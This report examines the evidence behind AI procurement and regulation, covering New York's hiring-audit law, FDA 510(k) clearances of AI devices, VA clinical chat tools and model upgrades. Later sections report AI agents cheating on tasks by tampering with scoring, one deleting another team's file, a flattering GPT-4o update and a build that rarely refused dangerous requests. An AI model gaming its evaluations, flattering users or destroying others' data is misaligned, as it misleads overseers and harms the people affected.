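*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for these audit results during the law's first months of enforcement. 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition, and the students may have missed some notices. When an employer posts nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law, which is the problem the title refers to.

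The city was in a better position to find out but did little. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right department.

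The 17 cases are potential violations that the city would have had to investigate further, but the gap between one and 17 at the same companies suggests that the department was not looking very hard. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that the city caught could soon face large fines.

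Connecticut has since taken a different approach. Mills reports that a state law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law gives employers a reason to test a tool before buying it, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely an applicant is to find out the tool was used and win a case.

### Evidence and paperwork

The 2011 bank guidance was more likely than Local Law 144 to produce useful evidence, mainly because of what firms were expected to measure. A bank compared the model's predictions with what its own borrowers did. A New York employer has to obtain a ratio that does not measure whether the tool works and may be based largely on other companies' applicants. The bank was also supposed to stop using a model that failed, while the employer only has to publish the result.

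Whether a firm can exempt itself matters just as much. An examiner could ask a bank for its list of models without waiting for a complaint. In New York, even the employer with the most to hide can decide privately that the law doesn't cover its software, and no one is likely to check. Stricter audit requirements would have made little difference to the 373 employers that had no audit to show.

One advantage of Local Law 144 is that anyone can read the audits employers post, including a company thinking of buying the same tool, whereas a bank's validation report stays in its files. If a supplier's credit model fails at one bank, the next bank may buy it because of the supplier's reputation and either repeat the validation or skip it.

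Firms' incentives probably also explain part of the difference. A bank sees which of its loans go bad, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Hospital staff similarly notice a sepsis model's false alarms long before its misses. An employer can use a poor screening tool for years and still be satisfied with the people it hired, so it needs an outside rule more than a bank does. Yet since April 2026 the bank rule has become more like New York's, leaving more to each bank's judgement about which models matter. The new guidance also doesn't cover the generative tools that banks are now buying.

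## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

American device law lets a company rely partly on a product that somebody else made, whereas the 2011 bank guidance called for evidence about the model a bank was buying. To sell a new device of moderate risk, a company usually has to show the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

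Nearly all AI devices reach the market this way. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances. Another 40 came through De Novo review, for low-risk or moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The remaining 21 came through premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective.

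An application that compares a new device with an earlier one, called a predicate, relies on the predicate's clearance rather than on the developer's reputation. The predicate can come from any company, so an unknown start-up can base its application on a competitor's product.

### The steps of a 510(k)

The company first chooses a predicate. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, this choice also determines the new device's classification and its "special controls", the evidence and labelling that the FDA requires for that type of product. A company that is unsure which predicate fits can ask the FDA before applying.

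Next, the company argues that the two devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. Two devices can share an intended use even if they detect different diseases. Their technology may also differ, as long as the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

The company then submits its evidence. For software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion on a scan is cancer, the special controls require a test showing that doctors do better with the software than without it. They also require a test of the software alone, with enough cases from important groups of patients. If the FDA agrees that the devices are equivalent, it sends a letter allowing the company to sell the new one. Clearance took a median of 151 days for AI devices in 2024, compared with 372 days for De Novo review (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled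 Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*).

The procedure does not generally require a prospective study, in which researchers try the device on new patients and follow what happens. This is sensible for software that reads images, because a developer can have doctors read stored scans from patients with known diagnoses, with and without the software. This method measures accuracy quickly and puts no patient at risk, but it doesn't show whether doctors in a busy clinic will use the results well or whether patients will be healthier.

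Many devices lack even a study of stored cases. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505, reported that there was none for 218, and were unclear for 180. Tests of benefit to patients are much rarer. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found only three devices, out of 1,357 authorised AI devices, whose makers had tested whether they improved patients' health.

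### From breast MRI to heart ultrasound

Three products show how far these comparisons can extend. QuantX went through De Novo review in 2017. It was the main predicate for Koios DS for Breast in 2019, and Koios was the main predicate for EchoGo Pro, from the British company Ultromics, in 2020.

| | QuantX | Koios DS for Breast | EchoGo Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Images | Breast MRI | Breast ultrasound | Heart ultrasound |
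| Disease | Breast cancer | Breast cancer | Coronary artery disease |
| Gain in doctors' AUC when using the software | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.054 |

Koios's software analyzed a different type of scan from QuantX but was for the same disease. Koios wrote in its application, which the software consultancy Innolitics has reproduced, that QuantX's maker had not disclosed how its algorithm worked, so Koios could not compare the two methods. It instead compared how much each product helped doctors. Koios had tested its software with 15 doctors on 900 cases, while QuantX's maker had used 19 doctors and 111 cases. The newer product had the larger test, and the comparison did not lower the standard of evidence at this step.

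EchoGo Pro analyses ultrasound images, as the earlier Koios product does, but for a different organ and disease. It estimates whether a patient has a badly narrowed coronary artery, yet the FDA cleared it under a regulation for software that assesses "lesions suspicious of cancer". Ultromics argued that both products analyse parts of an ultrasound image to help a doctor reach a diagnosis, and that the difference in disease did not affect safety or effectiveness. Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro* shows that the target for the software's own AUC was 0.882, the figure Koios had achieved on breast lesions. EchoGo Pro scored 0.927.

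That comparison means very little, because AUCs from different groups of patients are hard to compare even when the disease is the same. Ultromics' own study is better evidence. It used X-ray imaging of the arteries to establish who had the disease, and found that doctors were more accurate with the software. A hospital considering EchoGo Pro can judge it by that study without considering the breast software.

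Ultromics also stated that Koios had never had a recall related to its design, but when Ultromics first prepared its summary in June 2020, Koios had been cleared for only 11 months. Almarie and colleagues found that the predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024 had also been on the market only briefly, for a median of 2.2 years. In Ren and colleagues' data, the median recall came 15 months after authorisation, so some faults will emerge only after another company has used the device as a predicate.

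In another chain, the method changed as well. In 2022 Ultromics obtained clearance for EchoGo Heart Failure, which uses a neural network to look for one type of heart failure in an ultrasound video. Its predicate was Etiometry's T3, which calculates indices from bedside monitor readings. Two years later, Ultromics used EchoGo Heart Failure as the predicate for software that screens for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. In the summary published by the FDA (2024), the company described both products' intended use as "providing adjunctive information on the cardiovascular condition of a patient", a description that would fit almost any heart test.

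Here too, the company tested the new product on the task it was designed for. Innolitics' *EchoGo Heart Failure* reports a study of 1,285 past patients at eight American sites, in which the software detected 87.8% of those with the condition and correctly ruled it out in 82.0% of the others. About half the patients had the condition, so about 83% of the positive results were correct. In a clinic where one patient in ten has it, the same accuracy would mean that about 35% of positive results were correct. A buyer can't get that figure from the clearance alone, because it depends on how many of the buyer's own patients have the condition.

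*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced 98 imaging products back to their first predicates. All 25 that help doctors make a diagnosis descended from either QuantX or OsteoDetect. OsteoDetect looks for wrist fractures, but its descendants include breast cancer software and a tool for finding collapsed lungs. The study reported no such mismatches among the other 73 products, which detect or prioritise findings. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 originated from devices without AI.

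### Which devices companies recalled

If comparison with earlier devices lets weak products through, some of them should later need correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. A recalled device may stay in use if the company can correct it on site.

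Companies had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 involved delayed or lost function. The rest mostly involved physical or biochemical hazards. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. At the end of the study, 108 events remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

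Recalled devices without reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recall events each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. Their recalls also covered more units on average. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

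The difference between public and private companies was larger. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. After adjustment, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices as for private companies' devices (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Private companies had no clinical validation for 40% of their recalled devices. For smaller public companies the share was 96.9%, and for established ones it was 77.7%. These percentages cover only recalled devices, so they don't show that public companies validate fewer of their devices overall.

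The health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Lee and colleagues took their recall data from the FDA's own public database.

### Are large companies' devices worse?

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too early, and they call for further study. Their data also fit several other explanations.

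Counting recall events exaggerates the difference between public companies and the rest, because one device can have many events and a single fault that affects several devices counts once for each. The shares above imply about ten times as many events per device for public companies. The odds ratio avoids this by counting each device only as recalled or not. A ratio of 5.9 would fit recall rates of roughly 10% for public companies' devices and 2% for the others, which is still a large gap.

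Wider sales could explain much of what remains. Suppose each hospital that uses a device has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a particular fault in a given year. The chance that at least one hospital finds it that year is about 1% with ten customers and 39% with 500, although the device is no worse. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for sales. A company's share of all recalled units is an even poorer guide to quality, since a company that has sold more units has more to recall.

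The type of product probably matters too. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Large listed companies make many of the combined devices. According to Alshahrani, seven big manufacturers, including GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers, hold 72% of the authorisations for scanners and other imaging systems with AI. Companies may recall a scanner for a mechanical or electrical fault unrelated to its AI. Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty, but this does not fully separate the two types of product, because radiology includes both scanners and stand-alone software.

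Large companies may also report faults more thoroughly, because they have staff who collect complaints and deal with regulators, while a company that never looks for faults will have none to report. A small software company might fix the same fault in an ordinary update, which the study would have missed because it left out updates that weren't labelled as recalls.

The study therefore does not establish that large companies make worse AI devices, but it also gives hospitals no reason to assume that a big, established company's devices are safer. A stock exchange listing is only a rough measure of a company's standing, and it does not show what buyers believe. A fairer test would compare faults per thousand units in use among similar products.

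The finding on clinical validation is more useful to a buyer, who can check whether a study exists, but it is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues found raw recall rates of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap shrank when they adjusted for hardware, problem reports and other factors. For a typical combined device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. However, adjusting for problem reports may hide part of the benefit of validation, because a good study can prevent the problems that lead to a recall.

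### Getting future changes approved in advance

A clearance applies to a particular version of a device. The FDA cleared version 2.0 of Koios's breast software in 2019 and, according to FDA (2026) records, version 3.8 of Koios DS this July. Companies can make minor changes without a new 510(k), but they normally need one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

In a predetermined change control plan, a developer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will make and test each one, what result the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can release any version that follows the plan without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. General chat models mostly fall outside device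 law, so their makers can change them without such a plan.

An authorised plan might have saved Ultromics time when it updated EchoGo Heart Failure. The company retrained the model on more data, added steps for preparing the images, and applied for clearance of version 2.0. The FDA took 265 days to clear it, and 510k Database's *K240013 EchoGo Heart Failure (2.0)* lists no authorised plan.

Suppose instead that version 1.0 had come with a plan for retraining on more videos of the same kind. The plan might require a test on 1,000 new patients, half of them with the condition, from hospitals that supplied no training data. To pass, a new version would have to detect the condition in at least 85% of the patients who have it and correctly rule it out in at least 80% of the rest.

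A version that scored 90% and 84% would pass, and Ultromics could release it immediately with updated instructions. One that scored 92% and 76% would fail, even though it detected more of the sick patients, and customers would keep the old version. Software for detecting amyloidosis would fall outside the plan and need its own clearance, however well it performed.

Such a plan would also need to limit repeated attempts. A model that detects only 83% of patients with the condition has about a 13% chance of detecting at least 85% in a test of 500 such patients by luck. If the company tested ten such models and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 75%. Testing them all on the same patients would make the results less independent and lower that figure, but the plan should still require new patients after a failure.

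Few developers had such plans when the final guidance came out. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices they counted for 2024. Most of those companies had applied before the guidance was final, so current use may be higher. The FDA's public database records whether a clearance includes a plan, so a hospital can check.

An authorised plan is stronger than an attestation, because the FDA has agreed to the test and the passing mark beforehand. But the developer still runs the test, and the hospital may receive a model that nobody outside the company has examined. Buyers should ask for the test results for each update and repeat their local test when the model changes.

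### How much evidence a change needs

Critics want more evidence before a device goes on sale. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the FDA doesn't require them. Dai and colleagues recommend testing devices on people before authorisation, or incentives to collect data afterwards. Dai also suggests that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the company has published no clinical data or proof that the device works in practice. In 2023 the FDA drafted two guidance documents, one on choosing better predicates and one on when a 510(k) needs clinical data, but it had finalised neither by August 2025.

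The opposite complaint is that the procedure is already too slow for software. *Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* calls comparison with a fixed predicate "cumbersome" for products that need regular updates. A developer could not update its model every six months if each version took 265 days to clear. Requiring a full trial for every version would be worse. The model might be out of date before the trial ended, and patients would go without improvements that a few weeks of testing on stored scans could have confirmed.

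Both complaints are reasonable, but they mostly concern different changes. Retraining a model for the same disease on the same kind of image is a small change, and a test agreed in advance can usually show whether the new version is better. Moving from breast lesions to coronary arteries creates a new product, which should have to meet a standard set for heart disease. If mistakes could seriously harm patients, that standard should include a prospective study. The 510(k) route allows the FDA to ask for such evidence, but a broad definition of intended use makes it easy for a company to present a new task as a variation on an old one.

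## Chat tools at Veterans Affairs hospitals, and models that change after approval

General chat tools mostly fall outside the FDA's device rules, even when doctors use them to write medical notes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, gives its staff two such tools and lets them enter patients' information into both. One is VA GPT, which the department developed with Microsoft, according to FedScoop. The other is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an ordinary office product. A doctor might paste in the transcript of a visit, add a prompt and get back a draft note for the patient's record.

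The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) examines this practice. The inspectors could not determine how many clinicians used the tools for patient care, because the department had no way to measure it. VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to Task & Purpose, but many of them may have used it only for work other than patient care.

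The best evidence of clinical use came from an app that two employees built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes. Staff chose what to upload, so these numbers don't show what share of the tools' use was clinical. The department did not check the prompts or the notes they produced.

### Why the scribe needed a test and the chat tools did not

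*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and accompanies the White House budget office's April 2025 rules for buying it. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their health. Agencies should presume that certain uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who disagrees about a particular use has to explain why in writing.

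Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency has to test it, assess its likely effects and have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment. After deployment, the agency has to monitor the system, including for any changes made to it. An agency that can't see inside a model still has to test it, either by sending it questions and examining the answers or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Ontario let its scribe suppliers run the test themselves, but a buyer gets much better evidence by questioning the model directly.

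The VA classed Ambient AI Scribe, which it was piloting, as high-impact and applied these safeguards. It did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so the memorandum did not require anyone to test them first. Yet most of the clinical prompts in the sharing app did much the same job as the scribe.

The department's AI leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and they emphasised each user's own responsibility. The Office called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds links to websites while a chat tool writes new text. A doctor who opens a dubious website can see who published it, but a false sentence in a draft note looks like the rest of the note.

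The VA had a better argument available for not designating the chat tools high-impact. In early 2026, a VA official said that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. By that reasoning, a draft note is not a principal basis for any decision, because a doctor reads it before acting. But under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, and the same argument would have exempted the scribe.

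The department also seems never to have formally argued for exempting the chat tools. Its 2025 inventory listed 367 uses of AI, 215 of them high-impact. Nextgov reports that the inventory's category for uses the department had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not was empty. In the department's defence, agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards, and the inspectors finished their interviews in February.

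Leaders also wanted staff to get the tools quickly. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy but also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. The VA's own National Center for Patient Safety had no part in introducing the tools for clinical use. Its AI lead said that one meeting with the digital health office and several attempts at contact had led to no joint work.

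Instead of validation, the department relied on a comparison with search engines and on doctors' duty to check the drafts. The inspectors did not report that Microsoft's name influenced the decision. Undated slides by VA librarians come closer to the subject of reputation, advising staff to ask "Who made it?" when judging an AI tool. The librarians also wrote that it was "impossible for VA to vet them all" and listed VA GPT and Copilot as approved. Their advice doesn't show why the department approved these two.

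### What nobody had measured

The inspectors did not test how accurate the notes were. They searched the VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak reassurance, because the system had no category for AI and notes drafted with a chat tool carried no label. A colleague who found a mistake in one would not have known where it came from. The inspectors had warned in an earlier memo, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve such risks.

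The inspectors cited a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found that 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written clinical notes contained something false or invented. Of those errors, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, so about one sentence in 150 had a serious error. If errors fell at random, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The true share could be lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult notes, and today's models may make fewer errors. These figures also don't measure how the VA's own prompts perform.

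Finding out would not have taken long. The department could have run ten of the shared prompts for writing notes on 60 simulated visits each. At ten minutes per note, a clinician would have needed 100 hours to check all 600. The inspectors were more careful with their own use of AI. When they used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, they used structured prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they compared the output with the original documents.

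In May 2026, the VA agreed to write guidance that would require testing the performance of general chat tools before staff use them in clinical work, and monitoring them afterwards. It set a target of April 2027. It has also begun working with the Defense Department to add a category for AI to the reporting system the two departments share.

### One product name, several models

When the inspectors reviewed the tools, neither could search the web, so neither had access to current information. The VA later told the inspectors that web search was on in Copilot Chat. This may well be an improvement, since a doctor can now ask about a guideline that changed last month. But the tool can also draw on an unreliable website, and a test from before the change would not have covered that.

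M-25-21 calls this kind of change a "significant modification", defined as an update, or a new way of using a system, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. An agency's assessment of a high-impact system must explain how the agency will reassess the system after such a change. This requirement did not apply to Copilot Chat because the VA had not classed it as high-impact.

Users may not notice when the supplier replaces the model behind a tool, though they can notice when the tool starts searching the web. Copilot and similar tools use models hosted on the supplier's computers, so the customer never has a copy to keep. In autumn 2025, Microsoft announced that GPT-5 would become Copilot's default model during November. Users could switch it off at first but would later be unable to opt out, according to a copy of Microsoft's *GPT-5 becomes the default Copilot model* (2025). In December,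 Microsoft (2025) told administrators that they did not need to change anything.

The next changes went further because they involved a different developer. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude became the default for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* reports that two months later, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model across Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat. A Microsoft executive had told Fortune that "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill". One trainer's tests in Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* suggest that by mid-2026, many users could no longer see which GPT model they were using.

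Microsoft's notices were for its customers in general, and they don't show which of these changes reached the VA. But it is hard to say whose reputation a Copilot customer would be relying on, because the product keeps Microsoft's name while the model that writes the text may come from OpenAI one month and Anthropic the next.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

An organisation that builds its own tool on a hosted model has more control than a Copilot user. On Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting out models, a customer chooses a dated version, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Microsoft promises not to change that version's weights. Under the current terms, a standard version lasts 18 months and closes to new customers after 12.

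Customers on the ordinary plans can choose what happens next.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Upgrade when a new default appears | The model changes when Microsoft picks a new default, even if the old version is still available |
| Upgrade only at retirement | The customer keeps the old version until it retires, then gets the replacement |
| Never upgrade | The tool stops working when the old version retires |

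Customers who reserve their own computing capacity have to move to the replacement themselves. Nobody can get an extension, so staying on a fixed version only postpones the change.

Microsoft gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a standard version of a model and 30 days for a preview version. It names the replacement 90 to 120 days ahead, arguing that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved. That is a fair reason, but it leaves customers three or four months at most to test the replacement. In Microsoft's government clouds, the old and new versions typically overlap for only 30 days. Microsoft can retire a model sooner if it finds a security or compliance problem.

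Even under these clear terms, customers can have little chance to test a new model before it replaces the old one. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on one of its plans and automatically moved customers to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available on that plan until then, so customers could try it beforehand only on another plan. Microsoft's separate retirement schedule lists October 1 for one of the same versions, perhaps because the date depends on the plan.

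The inspectors did not report which models VA GPT used or who decided when to change them. Unlike the maker of a medical device, the supplier of a general chat tool needs no clearance or authorised plan for a major change. It only has to give whatever notice its contract requires.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The new version could still do worse on some of those cases, as in the following results.

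| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 70 of the old version's errors but makes 50 new ones in cases the old version got right, for a total of 80 errors. The same rise in accuracy could have come from 20 fixes and no new errors, so a buyer who sees only the two percentages cannot tell which happened.

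Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. If all errors do equal harm, the hospital gains, because it has 20 fewer. If a new error does more than 1.4 times as much harm as an old one (70 ÷ 50), the hospital loses. That could easily happen if the new version has stopped misspelling names but sometimes gets a dose wrong. The new version also may not be more accurate at all. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 about 8% of the time.

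Staff who have learned the old version's weaknesses may have even more trouble. Suppose they catch 80 of its 100 errors, so 20 get through. After the upgrade, they catch 24 of the 30 remaining old errors but only 20 of the 50 new ones, which occur where they had stopped looking. Now 36 errors get through, even though the model makes 80 errors instead of 100. To let only 20 through again, staff would have to catch 36 of the 50 new errors, or 72%.

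Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants worked with a simulated AI adviser and learned from experience when to accept its recommendations. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate one. If the new adviser made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, the people and the AI could do worse together than before. The researchers measured compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new one also gets right. In the table, that share is 850 out of 900, or 94%. They also showed that developers can raise it by penalising new errors during training, though this usually makes the new version somewhat less accurate.

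The participants in that experiment could learn the adviser's weaknesses because its errors followed a simple pattern. Errors in AI-written notes may be too irregular for doctors to learn, in which case doctors would lose less from an upgrade. There is little evidence from hospitals, since few researchers seem to have studied a clinical chat tool before and after its model changed.

Reports from office software suggest that some changes will be hard to detect automatically. According to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Microsoft's advice on moving to a new model, a replacement can make summaries longer and more hedged, or leave out fields that other software expects, without causing crashes or raising error rates. Doctors used to finding the main problem in the first line of a summary could miss it if the new model puts it in the fourth.

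### What carries over to the next version

A developer's organisation changes more slowly than its models. Its testing practices, security and conduct after a failure may carry over to the next version, so a buyer can reasonably count them in the developer's favour. The next version's behaviour on a particular task is much less certain.

SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, with the external filters off, an early build rarely refused dangerous requests, though earlier pre-release models had often refused them. Builds with full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated build that refused every request. The early build had lost a behaviour that a buyer might have taken for granted, and OpenAI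 restored it because it habitually lets outsiders test its models early.

OpenAI's testing had worked less well in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its standard evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing it quickly and explaining the failure frankly, but customers who depended on the model that week still had the faulty version.

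In July 2026, Microsoft added models to Copilot that OpenAI runs on its own systems. Microsoft promised customers the same security and data protection commitments as before, "except as otherwise disclosed", according to a copy of its *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, but it did not promise that Copilot's answers would stay the same.

A developer's own figures can be more reliable for one model than for another. Epic's accuracy claims, for example, held up much better for its second sepsis model than for its first.

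### How much one developer's models differ

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published test results that show large differences between models from the same company. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the way its work is scored. On the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, cheated in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

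Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, so the gap between 8.0% and 62.8% reflects the type of model as well as its age. But a buyer who trusted all three models because Google made them would have been seriously wrong about at least one.

The same results also include evidence for relying on a developer's reputation. Faisal notes that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer who knew only which companies had developed two agents would have done well to prefer one from either of these companies.

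Successive models from one developer can also behave alike. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three rates may not differ. One version's rate would have roughly predicted the next. The institute cautions that its automated monitor may have missed some cheating, so the true rates could be higher.

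Even a leading developer's model can do poorly on a particular task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human experts. Guessing would have scored 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance.

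A high general ranking doesn't guarantee that a model will do a particular job well either. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general ability.

### Newer versions are usually better

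Buyers who accept every upgrade without testing it have some reason to, because newer models are better on average at most things. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. The leading models' final scores doubled about every 15 months, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the human experts.

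Keeping an old version may also mean missing improvements that would prevent errors, and under terms like Microsoft's the old version will stop working anyway. The average improvement is a good enough reason to accept the new model for drafting emails or tidying up spreadsheets, where users can easily see and correct most mistakes. It is a weaker reason for medical notes, because the doctor may not notice what the new version leaves out.

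A hospital can check a changed model with a reasonable amount of work if it has kept the cases from its first test. For questions with definite answers, a computer can rerun all 1,000 cases and list the 50 whose answers have become wrong. Notes take longer because a clinician has to read them again, but 100 notes at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, which fits within the 30 days that Microsoft's government clouds typically allow. Without labels on the notes that staff drafted with a chat tool, the VA cannot tell from its routine records whether errors became more or less common after a model changed.

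## Introducing a system in stages

Veterans Affairs let its staff use general chat tools for medical notes before anyone had measured how often the tools made mistakes. It could instead have used staged deployment, in which a buyer expands a system's use in steps and bases each step on results from the one before. A buyer can begin this way even with a developer it barely trusts, because at first the system's output affects nobody.

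The table sets out five stages for a hospital introducing a warning model or a tool that writes notes.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients | Too many missed cases, or more alerts than staff can check | Clinicians and analysts who did not propose the purchase |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on live data, and faults in the data supply | Accuracy below an agreed minimum, or data that arrive late or not at all | The same group |
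| Limited use with review | How staff use the output, and which errors they overlook | A serious error that got past the user, or alerts that staff ignore | The department's head, with a patient safety officer who can overrule |
| Wider use | Whether results hold in other departments, and whether anyone benefits | Clearly worse results in one department, or no benefit | Hospital executives |
| Monitoring | Changes over time | Performance below the minimum set earlier | One named person with the power to switch the system off |

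Before each stage begins, the hospital should write down which results would lead it to stop. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on the project will be tempted to call almost any result good enough.

### Past cases and live cases

Duke University's health system follows a similar process for the models it builds. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke's analysts agree on targets with clinicians before building a model. They test it on past patients and, when possible, on patients from a later period and from Duke's community hospitals. They also measure the number of alerts per shift and the time it takes to check each one.

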